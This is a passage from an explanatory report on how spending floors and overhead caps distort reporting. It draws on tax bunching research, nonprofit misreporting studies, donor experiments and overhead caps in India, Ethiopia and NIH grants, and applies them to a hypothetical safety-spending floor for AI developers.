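A spending floor produces the reverse pattern, with a spike at or just above the floor and a gap below it. Suppose many firms have the costs in the model, the penalty is $5 million and audits are strict. Firms that would otherwise spend between about $8.5 million and $20 million on safety all report $20 million. Firms that would spend less ignore the rule, so no firm reports an amount between about $8.5 million and $20 million.

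A spike at the limit shows that organisations responded to it, but not whether they changed their spending or only how they reported it. Researchers can distinguish the two with a second measure that is harder to manipulate. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with wages reported by third parties, and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, a thesis on tax evasion, instead examines a point in the tax schedule where firms have little reason to change their real activity, so bunching there mostly reflects evasion. It estimates that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. Turnover involves fewer deductions than profit, which suggests that the choice of denominator affects how easily managers can relabel spending.

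Spending limits raise two further measurement problems. First, limits are usually round numbers, such as 20% or 65%, and people are drawn to round numbers anyway. Kleven and Waseem had to allow for this in Pakistan, and anyone looking for bunching at a 20% floor would need to check whether organisations also cluster at 10% and 30%. Second, managers may be under pressure even without a threshold. IZA World of Labor describes research on workplace giving campaigns in which people were less likely to give, and gave less, when the same charities' overhead ratios went up. A gradual penalty like this gives charities a reason to relabel spending at every level of overhead, so the relabelling would not produce a spike at any one ratio.

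### Organisations already above the floor

In the model, a firm that already spends $25 million on safety has no shortfall and ignores the new floor, assuming its reasons for spending that much stay the same. Suppose it would spend $12 million for its own purposes and adds $13 million to impress customers and potential employees, who can't evaluate the work but reward a higher figure. After the government sets a floor of $20 million, those outsiders may care only whether the firm meets it. If so, the firm gains nothing from the last $5 million and cuts it. It will still spend $20 million if meeting the floor is worth more to it than the $3.2 million cost of going from $12 million to $20 million (again using k = 0.1).

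A floor can also make it harder for people inside the firm to argue for spending more, because a finance director can point to an official standard and say that 20% is enough. Managers may also worry that if most firms report 25%, the regulator will raise the minimum to that level.

Other pressures can keep firms above the floor. A firm that is unsure of its final spending for the year will probably aim somewhat above it. If outsiders see each firm's exact share rather than just a pass or fail, they can keep rewarding higher shares. The Pakistani tax notches can't show whether these pressures outweigh the pull down to the floor, because they gave people below the threshold no reason to move up to it. If a floor did pull firms down, the spike there would contain more firms than were missing from below the floor, and fewer firms than expected would remain above it.

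### How much depends on the assumptions

The mix of real spending and relabelling in the model comes from the assumption that each becomes more expensive as the firm does more of it. If the cost per dollar were constant for both, the firm would use only the cheaper method, and a small change in the strength of audits could switch it from relabelling the whole shortfall to covering it all with real spending. Relabelling might also be hard to start, for example because the firm has to persuade the first accountant to go along with it. In that case, a firm with a small shortfall would probably just spend the money.

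The model also treats all relabelling as something audits can discourage. Suppose the firm has $10 million of dual-use work, meaning research that advances both safety and capabilities, and the rule lets it count all of this as safety. The firm then has a gap of only $4 million to fill. It adds $1 million of real spending when further relabelling is cheap, and only $3 million when audits are strict. With strict audits, its safety spending excluding the dual-use work is therefore $9 million instead of $16.5 million. Auditors can't do much about a classification that the rules allow, so a loose definition can undo most of the benefit of strict audits.

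Firms may be more attentive than the taxpayers in Pakistan. Kleven and Waseem found that people with more experience of filing taxes were less likely to end up in a dominated range, and a large company has a finance department to watch for one. But the department that knows the rule may not control the budget. The values of c and k will also vary between firms and over time, and the ratios used here are not estimates. Researchers have, however, measured relabelling in firms that face real incentives to report more research.

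### Average and marginal value

The model counts every real dollar of safety spending equally, but even a perfectly audited ratio doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve. ArtsJournal's *efficiency in fund raising a technical note* (2014) illustrates this with arts organisations, which raised an average of $8 for every $1 they spent on fundraising. An organisation with that average could still lose money by hiring another fundraiser, because the most promising donors are probably already on its list.

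Suppose two charities each spend $1 million on fundraising. The first raises $8 million, but another $100,000 of fundraising would bring in only $80,000. The second raises $2 million, and another $100,000 would bring in $300,000. The first charity has a much better ratio of fundraising costs to donations, 12.5% against 50%, but only the second should expand its fundraising. A 35% cap on that ratio would push the second charity to cut spending that brings in three times what it costs.

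Steinberg, who took up the donor's side of this question in *Should donors care about fundraising?* (1986), has argued that cost ratios are irrelevant to how much a charity should spend on fundraising. A charity that wants as much money as possible for its services should keep spending until one more dollar of fundraising brings in only one more dollar. At that point its average cost could be high or low, depending on how easily it attracted its earlier donors. Tinkelman used three large data sets in *The Decision-Usefulness of Nonprofit Fundraising Ratios* and found results consistent with the theory that a charity's past average ratio generally differs from its future marginal ratio.

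The same applies to a safety floor. A developer that spends 25% on safety may have run out of good projects that its staff could take on this year, while one that spends 5% may have an excellent project waiting for money. Someone comparing the two percentages might conclude that the second developer needs to spend more, and in this case they would be right. But they would reach the same conclusion if the second developer's unfunded projects were all poor, because its percentage would still be 5%.

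## Misreported overhead in nonprofits

Charities usually have to spend something to raise donations, yet many report on Form 990 that they spent nothing on fundraising. Researchers often start with these zeros because a false zero is easier to spot than a figure that is merely too low. The best-known count comes from the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, a five-year study of more than 250,000 filings. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* (Wing, Pollak and colleagues, August 2006) reported that 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions claimed no fundraising costs. The figure is for 2000, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. A quarter of charities with contributions of $1 million to $5 million claimed no fundraising costs, as did nearly a fifth of those above $5 million.

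The Scripps Howard News Service later found that 15,389 nonprofits, or 41% of those with annual budgets of $1 million or more, reported no fundraising costs. Comparing this share with the earlier 37% can't show a trend, although Nonprofit Quarterly describes the Scripps figure as apparently higher. The 37% covers nonprofits that received a certain amount in donations, while Scripps selected them by budget and may have included many that rely on fees and do hardly any fundraising. The Scripps share ranged from 28.9% in the District of Columbia to 63.7% in Idaho. The 22,598 groups that reported a cost spent an average of seven cents per dollar raised.

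### When zero is the right answer

Some reports of zero fundraising costs are accurate, for example when a separate foundation raises all of a hospital's donations. Wing and colleagues studied nine organisations in detail, and in three of the five largest, one legal entity reported all or almost all of the group's management and fundraising costs. Other charities get money from federated campaigns such as United Way, which raise it centrally and pass it on. *How fundraising is carried out in U.S. nonprofit organizations*, a paper based on a national survey, acknowledges that zero-cost fundraising often has a legitimate explanation.

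Yetman and Yetman (2004), in *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations*, were more sceptical. Charities have to send receipts to donors and keep records of gifts, and the cost counts as fundraising on Form 990, however small. They therefore expected almost every charity with $100,000 or more in donations to report some fundraising cost, but in IRS data for 1985 to 2000 only 54% did. This is a good argument that most reports of zero fundraising cost are technically wrong, but a charity that spent $300 on receipts and reported nothing has barely changed its ratio.

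Other false reports of zero have omitted much larger sums. Lipman reported in *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game*, an article on returns from the late 1990s, that Trinity University in San Antonio had claimed no fundraising costs, while its own financial statements showed $2.5 million over three years.

### Comparing filings with other records

Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, tested whether charities that reported zero fundraising expenses were misreporting. Michelle Yetman described their method in an interview with Byrne (2024), *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*. They searched these charities' websites for signs of fundraising. They also obtained audited financial statements for a sample of charities, and these often showed fundraising expenses when the same charity's Form 990 showed none.

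Audited statements are stronger evidence than a website, which can't show how much a charity spent. But audited statements cover a whole group of related organisations, so a mismatch with one member's Form 990 could come from an affiliate's costs. Krishnan and colleagues concluded that inappropriate reporting explained the zeros "at least partly".

Krishnan and colleagues then looked at whether charities with more to gain were more likely to misreport. Earlier research had linked higher programme ratios to larger donations and higher pay for managers, so they built a measure of each incentive. They found more misreporting where the incentives were stronger. Deliberate misreporting would produce this pattern, since a charity gains little from hiding fundraising costs if its donors ignore the ratio, and there is no obvious reason why honest mistakes would. But this is a correlation, and charities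 with ratio-conscious donors may differ from others in ways that affect their bookkeeping. Yetman told Byrne that misreporting is hard to prove, and said only that the results "suggested" it was intentional.

Accurate reporting can lower a charity's rating. CFO (2007), a magazine for finance executives, described a telemarketing campaign that raised $3.6 million for the Cancer Fund of America, of which the charity received less than $450,000. The charity correctly reported the telemarketer's share as a fundraising expense. Fundraising came to more than 55% of its $17 million budget in 2005, and Charity Navigator gave it one star out of four. A charity with the same costs could have avoided that rating by recording only the money it received from the telemarketer.

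### Asking managers without exposing them

Few managers would admit to misreporting in an ordinary survey, so Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa (2024), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, used a list experiment, which hides each person's answer inside a total. In the basic version, managers answer several questions with numbers but tell the researchers only the sum. A randomly chosen group also gets a sensitive question, such as how many percentage points they take off their overhead ratio. Because the groups are random, their answers to the other questions should average about the same, so any difference between the average totals comes from the sensitive question. If the totals averaged 52 with the sensitive question and 42 without it, managers would be taking off 10 points on average.

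Kim and colleagues used a double-list version, which has two lists and puts the sensitive question in a different one for each group, so both groups contribute to the estimate. They found that managers may lower their overhead ratios by about 10 percentage points (range 7 to 16). That is large compared with the limits funders use. A charity with 25% overhead that reported 10 points less would pass a 15% cap.

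The estimate is an average, so it would be the same if every manager understated overhead by 10 points or if a third of them understated it by 30. It also doesn't identify the charities involved, and it isn't based on a check of their accounts. Secrecy gives managers less reason to lie, but those who don't know their true ratio still can't report it accurately. In the Overhead Cost Project's survey of more than 1,500 nonprofits, barely a third said they tracked staff time by function in each payroll period. The others have no precise figure to compare with the one they reported.

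In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues showed participants short descriptions of nonprofits and found significant distrust of low reported overhead. This could hurt honest charities, because readers who expect every charity to underreport overhead by 10 points may assume that a truthful 25% is really 35%.

### Pay and the willingness to inflate a ratio

In *Understanding and Deterring Misreporting in Nonprofits*, Chan and Zhang (2021) assigned the true ratios themselves, so they could tell exactly who was misreporting. *Why Do Nonprofits Misreport Their Financial Performance?*, an article from Chan's business school, Texas McCombs, describes the experiment. Participants on an online labour platform chose between managing a nonprofit that raised money for a real charity of their choice and a job that raised nothing for charity. The nonprofit job paid less than the alternative for some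 participants and more for others, at random.

Some participants played nonprofit managers and others played donors. Each manager privately received a programme ratio, which determined how much of the donors' money would reach the charity. The manager could report this ratio honestly or inflate it. Donors could choose a nonprofit by its reported ratio or choose an audit, which sent their money to the nonprofit with the higher true ratio.

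Without penalties, lower-paid and higher-paid managers misreported at similar levels overall. But higher-paid managers who cared about the charity's mission, about a third of the higher-paid group, inflated the ratio 14% of the time, compared with 33% for equally committed managers on lower pay. Chan suggests that people who have given up income for a cause feel entitled to break rules on its behalf. Penalising the organisation deterred misreporting better when pay was low, and penalising the manager worked better when pay was high.

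Inflating a number in an online task is very different from signing a false federal return, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real managers misreport. Participants also chose their jobs after seeing the pay, and the two groups of committed managers may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is evidence against treating a modest salary as a sign of honest accounts.

### Ratios that hardly move

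A charity can also keep its ratio steady by changing how it divides its costs. Ling and Roberts (2024), in *Identical ratios*, looked for nonprofits whose total spending changed by at least 5% in a year while their programme ratio moved by less than half a percentage point. Growth normally changes the ratio. For example, if a charity's spending rises by 15% and its office costs stay fixed, its overhead share should fall.

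The data covered 17,451 annual filings from 4,063 mostly large nonprofits between 2003 and 2015, excluding filings with zero fundraising costs. The ratio was "identical" by this definition in 23% of these filings. That share alone is not evidence of manipulation, because if yearly changes in the ratio followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, about 23% would be smaller than half a point by chance.

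Ling and Roberts tested whether identical ratios were more common where managers had a reason to want them. They used each nonprofit's previous eight years of data to estimate how strongly its donations and executive pay responded to the ratio. Identical ratios were more likely where donations or pay responded more strongly to the ratio, where the nonprofit had government grants, and in states with more laws on nonprofits. A moderate increase in the factors in their model, which also included size and age, raised the probability of an identical ratio by 14 percentage points. These patterns held for nonprofits that reported identical ratios repeatedly but not for those that did so only once, so many of the single cases were probably due to chance.

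The incentives also seem weak for most organisations. A one-point rise in the programme ratio was associated with an average rise of 6.1% in donations, but the median rise was only 0.2%, and the median change in pay was zero. The averages are high because a minority of nonprofits have very responsive donors or boards.

Ling and Roberts also examined how managers might have kept the ratio unchanged. For each type of expense, they compared how often a nonprofit changed the share assigned to programmes in years when its ratio stayed identical and in other years. Of the 2,106 nonprofits in this analysis, 1,936 consistently changed the shares of several expenses at once. The most likely candidates for manipulation were employee benefits, payroll taxes, office expenses and travel, which managers can plausibly divide in many ways. Accounting and legal fees were among the least likely, because the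 IRS assigns most of them to management. An auditor who sees a suspiciously stable ratio could check the more flexible expenses first.

Ling and Roberts found little sign that programme ratios bunch at raters' thresholds, such as the BBB Wise Giving Alliance's 65%. The ratios did cluster at 82%, but no major rater uses that number as a benchmark. They point out that these findings don't rule out nonprofits managing their ratios to please raters.

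### Deliberate misreporting and honest mistakes

Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2006), in *Misreporting Fundraising*, tested whether poor accounting skills could explain the errors. They used outside data from the reports that professional telemarketers file with state regulators, covering 20,203 campaigns in eight states between 1995 and 2004. They removed duplicates and matched what they could to Form 990s. Their main analysis covered about 4,000 annual filings by 1,382 nonprofits, all known to have paid someone to raise money.

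The rules require a charity to report all the money a telemarketer collects for it as revenue and the telemarketer's fee as a fundraising expense. In one of Keating and colleagues' examples, a charity spends $60,000 on programmes, $10,000 on management and $20,000 on fundraising. It then hires a telemarketer who collects $25,000, keeps $18,750 and hands over $6,250, which the charity spends on programmes.

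| How the charity treats the $18,750 fee | Programme ratio |
|---|---|
| Reports all of it as fundraising | 58% |
| Reports half as fundraising and half as programmes | 66% |
| Leaves it out and records only the $6,250 | 69% |

In 27% of filings, the charity appeared to have left out its telemarketers' fees, because it reported either no fundraising expenses or fewer contributions than the telemarketers had collected. In another 9%, the charity reported some fundraising expenses, but less than the fees alone. Some of these mismatches could come from campaigns that ran across two accounting years. When Keating and colleagues compared one year of campaigns with three years of Form 990 figures, the shares fell to 14% and 4%, which they treat as minimums.

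The charities that left out fees were mostly small, with median assets of $255,000, compared with about $3.5 million for the others. In a more detailed subset of the data, only 52% of the charities that left out fees used accrual accounting, which records income and costs when they arise rather than when cash changes hands, compared with 92% of the others. Charities with the most expensive campaigns had the strongest reason to misreport, yet they were no more likely to do so. Keating and colleagues concluded that unfamiliarity with accounting explains more of the misreporting than a wish to look efficient does.

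Inexperience is a plausible explanation, since a volunteer treasurer might naturally record only the cheque that arrived and leave out the telemarketer's fee. This mistake improves the ratio even if nobody intends it to. But the method was much better at catching small charities. A large charity could leave out every telemarketing fee and still pass if it received enough other donations and reported some fundraising expenses. Keating and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed misreporting by large organisations, so their data can't show how much of the problem is due to inexperience.

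Other evidence shows that many nonprofits do struggle with the forms. In the Overhead Cost Project's survey, only 25% of nonprofits with foundation grants correctly classed the cost of writing grant proposals as fundraising. One of the nine organisations that Wing and colleagues studied in detail reported zero fundraising costs on its Form 990, although its audit showed more than $500,000. A tax specialist at its audit firm had prepared the form, and almost a year later nobody at the organisation had noticed the error.

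Nonprofits also make reporting mistakes that hurt them, which can't be attempts to impress donors. Since 2008, Form 990 has asked whether an organisation suffered a significant diversion of assets, which essentially means theft. Yetman told Byrne that in a study she and her co-authors had not yet published, about 5% of the organisations had answered yes and then described something harmless, such as selling a building.

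Some misreporting is deliberate, however. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the head of a $1.4 million Rhode Island nonprofit admitted to a Scripps reporter that she left certain costs out of the fundraising and management categories to keep her overhead rate down. Many managers fall somewhere between deliberate misreporting and confusion when they estimate at the end of the year how their staff spent their time. At eight of the nine organisations that Wing and colleagues studied, some staff costs depended on such estimates, which tended to produce low figures for management and especially fundraising. As Steinberg said of joint costs, managers can report such figures without feeling that they are lying.

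Inexperience probably matters most in small charities. It explains much less about the large nonprofits that Ling and Roberts studied, where bigger and older organisations were more likely to report identical ratios.

### What audits and enforcement have corrected

Audits seem to reduce the most obvious errors, such as leaving out a cost entirely. Keating and colleagues estimated that charities subject to a state or federal audit requirement were 34 percentage points less likely to omit telemarketing fees, after adjusting for size and other differences. They found no such effect on charities reporting the fees but moving part of them out of fundraising. Nearly all the charities in that comparison were subject to audits, so it was unlikely to detect an effect, but misclassified costs are also harder to challenge than omitted ones.

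The evidence on whether outside accountants and stricter rules reduce misreporting is mixed. Krishnan and colleagues found less misreporting among nonprofits that used an outside accountant, and less after the 1998 standard on joint costs. Keating and colleagues found neither effect in the telemarketing data. Their sample included police and fire support groups and other organisations that aren't charities, which may explain part of the disagreement.

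In 2006, Wing and colleagues blamed auditors for much of the problem. They wrote that auditors did not consider the division of costs between programmes, management and fundraising an important audit issue, and did not apply audit standards to Form 990, the document donors read. They suggested that an auditor who finds weak methods should first write to the charity's managers. If nothing changes, the auditor should insist on an explanation in the notes to the accounts the next year, and consider a qualified opinion (a formal statement of the auditor's reservations) in the third.

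An audit can also miss fraud. Yetman and Yetman describe a charity that collected more than $100 million a year to pass on to other charities. It wrote cheques to them, recorded the payments and then voided the cheques. Its auditor had approved its accounts every year since its founding, and the scheme came out only when two former employees alerted the authorities. The charity had reported no management or fundraising costs on its Form 990 and had listed 24% of its spending as "other".

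The IRS does little to check the forms. Yetman told Byrne that the agency doesn't audit them because no tax is due and it lacks resources. Marcus Owens, a former head of its exempt organisations division, told Scripps that prosecutions for false returns were "rare or nonexistent". He thought state regulation might explain some of the variation between states, because some states review the financial data they receive and others "throw them away".

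Lenders and large funders may be more effective because they can withhold money. Yetman and Yetman found that nonprofits with municipal bonds, government grants or money from federated campaigns were more likely to report at least some management costs. State reporting requirements were also associated with better reporting, but broader legal powers over nonprofits were not. Nonprofits with careful accountants may find it easier to get bonds and grants, so monitoring may not explain all of the difference.

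For fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2017, US accounting rules require all nonprofits to break down their expenses in their financial statements, much as they do on Form 990. Auditors now have to examine how a charity divides its costs, which addresses part of Wing and colleagues' complaint. Ling and Roberts's data end in 2015, too early to show whether reporting improved. Ling and Roberts also warn that more attention to the ratio could strengthen the incentive to manage it.

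Telfer School of Management's *Getting to the bottom of financial disclosure issues in the not-for-profit sector* describes an experiment with 189 nonprofit directors, in which more transparent expense disclosures led directors to monitor managers more closely. Directors monitored less when they thought donors were weighing financial and nonfinancial performance together. If donors stop fixating on overhead, managers may therefore have less reason to misreport it, but boards may also monitor them less.

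Enforcement may also change how charities misreport. Ling and Roberts cite research in which stronger state regulation was associated with less underreporting of fundraising costs, including fewer false zeros, but they found more identical ratios in the more heavily regulated states. The second association is fairly weak and appeared only for charities, not for schools or hospitals. Their explanation is that regulators already know to look for zeros, while a ratio that never changes attracts little attention.

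## Underinvestment in nonprofits under overhead limits

A charity whose overhead exceeds a 15% cap can misreport its spending and carry on as before, but if it reports honestly, it must cut overhead, for example by leaving a finance post empty or keeping its old computers. The ratio improves at once, while the damage may take years to appear. Gregory and Howard (2009), of the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan Group, argued in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* that such cuts are common and lead to further cuts.

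In their account, the cycle starts with funders who expect unrealistically low overhead. Nonprofits feel pressure to conform, so they spend too little on overhead and report even less than they spend. Funders take the low reports as proof that good organisations can run this cheaply, so they expect even lower overhead next time. A nonprofit can't easily escape the cycle alone, because if it reports its true costs it may lose its funding to others that don't.

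### Funders' limits and weak systems

Gregory and Howard's best evidence concerns how much overhead institutional funders cover. They studied four national youth charities, all of which had government contracts that allowed no more than 15% for indirect costs. Foundations typically allowed 10% to 15%. One Bridgespan client added up the hours its staff spent on a government grant's reporting requirements and found that administration took up about 31% of the grant's value, though the funder had allowed only 13%. In a survey of 820 foundations, only 20% said their grants included enough overhead to cover the time grantees spent on reporting.

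In the Overhead Cost Project's survey, 36% of nonprofits felt pressure from government agencies to limit overhead, 30% from donors and 24% from foundations.

The evidence of harm is more anecdotal. At one network of youth programmes, staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand, and one employee spent half her time typing results into an antiquated database. If the network counted those hours as programme work, not buying a better system improved its ratio by keeping overhead down and adding to programme salaries. Another organisation freed up staff time worth $350,000 a year by investing in technology. These cases come from a consultancy's clients and interviews, so they show that underinvestment can be expensive but not how often it happens.

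The four youth charities also reported overhead of 13% to 22%, but their actual rates were 17% to 35%. A funder who relied on the reports would have underestimated what such organisations cost to run.

According to Bridgespan (2016), the Ford Foundation doubled the overhead rate it pays grantees to 20% of direct project costs in January 2016, after seeing data on what they spent.

### How donors react to overhead

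Individual donors set no contract terms, so they can contribute to the cycle only if they punish high overhead in some other way. Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014) tested whether donors do so in *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*. They asked 449 students to direct a $100 donation to one of two charities, and carried out one randomly selected student's choice. Overhead was always zero for Kids Korps USA, which encourages young people to volunteer, but varied for charity: water, which provides clean drinking water.

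In an experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, 73% of students chose charity: water when it had no overhead. The share was 67% at 5% overhead, a difference that could be due to chance, and 49% at 50% overhead. When another group learned that someone else had already covered the 50% overhead, 71% chose the charity. The researchers concluded that donors mainly want their own money to reach the cause. If donors had seen high overhead as a sign of waste, it should have discouraged them regardless of who paid for it.

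But overhead in this experiment also determined how much money the charity received. A student who chose charity: water at 50% overhead sent it only $50. Anyone who wanted to provide as much clean water as possible had good reason to object, so the result doesn't show that donors are making a mistake.

IZA World of Labor describes a study with the same problem. Donors on an online giving platform were less likely to fund teachers' projects when the platform's charges were higher, even though these charges had nothing to do with a project's quality. They may have cared only because more of each dollar went to the platform.

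Gneezy and colleagues' field experiment is better evidence. They sent 40,000 letters on behalf of an education foundation, in four versions of 10,000 each. A private gift assigned to overhead attracted more money than the same gift used as seed money or as a match.

| Letter | Share who gave | Total given | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private gift mentioned | 3.36% | $8,040 | $23.93 |
| $10,000 as seed money | 4.75% | $13,220 | $27.83 |
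| $10,000 to match donations | 4.41% | $12,210 | $27.69 |
| $10,000 to cover overhead | 8.55% | $23,120 | $27.04 |

The advantage over the other two uses of the gift came entirely from more people giving. The overhead letter also told readers that raising money for a $20,000 project could involve overhead of around $10,000. Readers who saw high overhead as a warning should have been alarmed, yet this group gave the most. (Many of them probably didn't do the arithmetic.)

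A charity with a generous patron can use this result to raise more money without cutting its overhead, but doing so may make things harder for other charities. Smile Train, which treats children with cleft lips and palates, told donors that all of their money went to programmes, because its founding supporters paid for everything else. Gregory and Howard see such claims as one source of unrealistic expectations.

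Later experiments confirm that people dislike overhead, but suggest that their reaction depends on the circumstances. Charles, Sloan and Schubert (2020), in *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, repeated the test online with people who weren't students. When someone else paid for the overhead, the results were mixed, and some aversion remained at 33% overhead. In the survey experiment *How High Is Too High?*, donations to human service charities fell substantially when overhead reached 35%, but donations to health care charities didn't fall until it reached 50%.

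The way a charity describes its overhead also affects support for it. Qu and Levine Daniel (2020), in *Is "overhead" a tainted word?*, asked 1,482 people which of two imaginary disaster charities should get $100. When both spent 5% on overhead, 72% chose the one providing emergency relief, but only 39% did when its overhead was 26%. That share rose to 48% when the description explained that the money built long-term capacity, and to 55% when it left out the word "overhead". The choice was hypothetical, and even the best wording recovered only about half of the lost support.

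All of these experiments showed donors an overhead figure or a message about overhead, but donors may otherwise never look for one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Overhead spending has little impact on giving, study suggests* describes a survey of 1,000 donors, 57% of whom thought nonprofits spent too much on overhead. Only one in five could closely guess the share their favourite charity spent on it. This fits Ling and Roberts's finding that a one-point rise in the programme ratio had almost no effect on donations at the median nonprofit. Government agencies and foundations write their limits into contracts, so they probably put more pressure on nonprofits than most individual donors do.

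There is less evidence for the last link, in which low reported overhead lowers expectations further. Qu and Levine Daniel cite surveys in which the average overhead that American donors considered reasonable fell from 22% in 2012 to 19% in 2018. The theory predicts a fall, and this one happened despite the "Overhead Myth" campaign, but the surveys can't show that lower reported costs caused it.

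### The fall in reported overhead after 1985

If the starvation cycle operates across the nonprofit sector, average overhead should fall over time. Lecy and Searing (2014) looked for this in *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*. They describe their data as covering 25 years, though the main series runs from 1985 to 2007. It uses IRS sample files, which over-represent large organisations. After adjusting for size and field, they found that overhead fell by 2.6 percentage points, or $26,000 a year for a nonprofit with a $1 million budget.

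| Share of total spending, as reported | 1985 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 19.1% | 15.3% |
| Fundraising | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Overhead (both) | 20.9% | 18.3% |

Administration fell by more than total overhead because charities put a growing share of their money into fundraising. More competition for donations could explain this increase, but we wouldn't expect it if charities were cutting whatever donors dislike.

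Lecy and Searing also compared types of expense across all functions. The shares spent on staff wages and professional fees (accountants, lawyers and outside fundraisers) fell. The share spent on executive pay rose, while the shares spent on benefits and general operating costs changed little. They could not tell whether nonprofits employed fewer staff or paid them less. Some of the rise in executive pay may come from nonprofits giving managers grander titles, and some of the fall in professional fees may come from nonprofits hiring accountants as employees.

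The decline does not seem to be due to a change in the sample. Lecy and Searing compared all filers in 1998 with filers of similar size in 2003 and found that reported overhead had fallen among those with revenue above $100,000.

The timing fits the theory less well. About three-quarters of the adjusted fall in overhead had happened by 1993, before GuideStar or Charity Navigator existed, so online ratings can't have started it. Overhead reached its lowest point in 2003, then rose almost half a point by 2007. A self-reinforcing cycle should have kept pushing overhead down, unless charities had already cut as much as they could.

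Misreporting could in principle account for the whole fall. Kim and colleagues estimated that managers understate their overhead ratios by about 10 points, and that understatement would need to have grown by only 2.6 points over 22 years to produce the fall. Lecy and Searing acknowledge that they can't separate real cuts from changes in reporting, and assume that both contributed.

Their data give mixed evidence on whether overhead really fell. The share of the sample reporting no overhead at all, the crudest form of misreporting, fell from about 13% in 1985 to less than 8% in 2007, though this may be partly because the sample came to include more organisations. Total professional fees also fell, which suggests a real change, because relabelling an accountant's fee as programme spending lowers reported overhead but leaves total fees the same. Staff wages fell too, but they include the wages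 of programme staff, so their fall is not direct evidence of thinner administration.

### Overhead and attendance at arts organisations

Altamimi and Liu tested whether lower overhead makes nonprofits worse at their work, using attendance at US museums, theatres and other arts organisations as the measure of success. Their article in The Conversation, *Nonprofits may need to spend about one-third of their budget on overhead*, describes data from 22,328 organisations between 2008 and 2018. Attendance was highest at organisations that spent 35% of their budget on overhead. It was 9% lower at those that spent far too little and 30% lower at those that spent far too much.

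An early version of the study, which Altamimi and Liu (2019) presented at a conference, explains the method. They estimated attendance from the overhead ratio h and its square. Leaving out the other variables, the equation is

attendance = a + b₁h + b₂h².

If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, attendance follows an inverted U that peaks at h = −b₁/(2b₂). The curve is nearly flat around the peak, so missing the optimum by a little barely reduces attendance. An organisation 10 points from the peak loses only a quarter as much attendance as one 20 points away.

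It is also uncertain where the peak lies. The early version, with data to 2016, put it at 31% overall, 30% for free attendance and 37% for paid attendance. The final estimate of 35% happens to match the maximum overhead under the BBB Wise Giving Alliance's standard, which requires charities to spend at least 65% on programmes. Many funders cap overhead at 10% to 15%, far below any of these estimates, even allowing for differences in how funders define overhead.

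In the published study, Altamimi and Liu found the inverted U with several different statistical models, but overhead ratios were not randomly assigned. Suppose a theatre loses its audience and cancels shows while its office costs stay the same. Its overhead ratio rises because attendance fell, which would produce the right-hand side of the curve even if high overhead did no harm. Misreporting also distorts the ratios. If the theatres understated theirs by 10 points, a reported 35% would really be 45%.

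Attendance is also an unusual outcome because arts organisations can increase it by spending on marketing. A homeless shelter has no reason to advertise to fill more beds. Altamimi and Liu decline to recommend 35% as a new benchmark, even for the arts.

Altamimi and Liu's later work suggests one way that saving money on staff can hurt. *Relying heavily on contractors can cut attendance by 27%* describes arts organisations that try to save by hiring contractors and temporary workers instead of full-time employees. Lecy and Searing also cite research finding that nonprofits in the lowest fifth for administrative costs were more vulnerable to financial shocks.

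### What overhead limits can catch

The arts study also supports some kind of limit on overhead, because the loss of attendance was more than three times as large when overhead was extremely high as when it was extremely low. Outsiders have reason to worry about very high overhead, and a ratio is an easy way to find it.

The Cancer Fund of America received one star from Charity Navigator after correctly reporting its telemarketers' fees. Lecy and Searing cite a 2013 report that the charity spent more than two-thirds of its budget on fundraising, and 13 times as much on high salaries for the founder's relatives as on programmes. The charity was rated poorly for honest accounting, but a donor who followed the rating would have avoided a bad charity.

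Lecy and Searing criticize overhead ratios but accept that the ratios help guard against flagrant abuse. They also cite evidence that watchdogs offer little protection against the most common types of fraud. A bookkeeper who steals from a well-run charity, for example, may hardly change its overhead ratio.

A limit meant to catch extreme cases can be lenient. A 65% programme floor allows the spending levels at which arts organisations did best, and it still excludes a charity that spends two-thirds of its budget on fundraising. Lowering the overhead cap from 35% to 15% would catch few additional frauds of that kind but would affect many ordinary charities. The case for a strict cap therefore depends on there being waste at ordinary levels of overhead, for which the evidence is much weaker.

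### Legal caps in India and Ethiopia

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 let organisations spend up to 50% of the foreign donations they received in a year on administration. A 2020 amendment lowered the cap to 20%, which organisations can exceed only with the government's permission.

The cap is set as a share of foreign donations, so a charity with enough Indian money can use that to pay for its offices. The rules under the Act count managers' pay, rent, accounting and the cost of writing reports as administration, but not the salaries of teachers in a school or doctors in a hospital. An organisation that runs schools can therefore meet the cap more easily than one that mainly coordinates or advises others.

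Ethiopia's Charities and Societies Proclamation of 2009 required charities to spend at least 70% of their budget on their purposes and at most 30% on administration. Official guidance interpreted administration broadly, so costs such as monitoring projects could count towards the 30%. A 2019 law replaced this "70/30 rule" with a cap on administration of 20% of total income, but counted only costs unrelated to carrying out projects.

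The new cap can be easier to meet even though it is lower. Suppose a charity spends all its income, with 15% going to its head office and 20% to travel and monitoring for its projects. If both count as administration, its ratio is 35% and it fails a 30% cap. If only the head office counts, its ratio is 15% and it passes a 20% cap.

The Indian and Ethiopian laws combined overhead caps with other restrictions, so if nonprofits shrank or closed afterwards, the caps were only one of several possible causes. India's 2020 amendment also banned organisations from passing foreign donations on to other groups. Ethiopia's 2009 law also barred human rights work by organisations that got more than 10% of their money from abroad.

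### The 15% cap on US research grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, announced a much stricter limit on 7 February 2025. It would cap payments for indirect costs, such as utilities and administrators' salaries, at 15% of direct costs. The cap would apply to both new and existing grants from the next business day.

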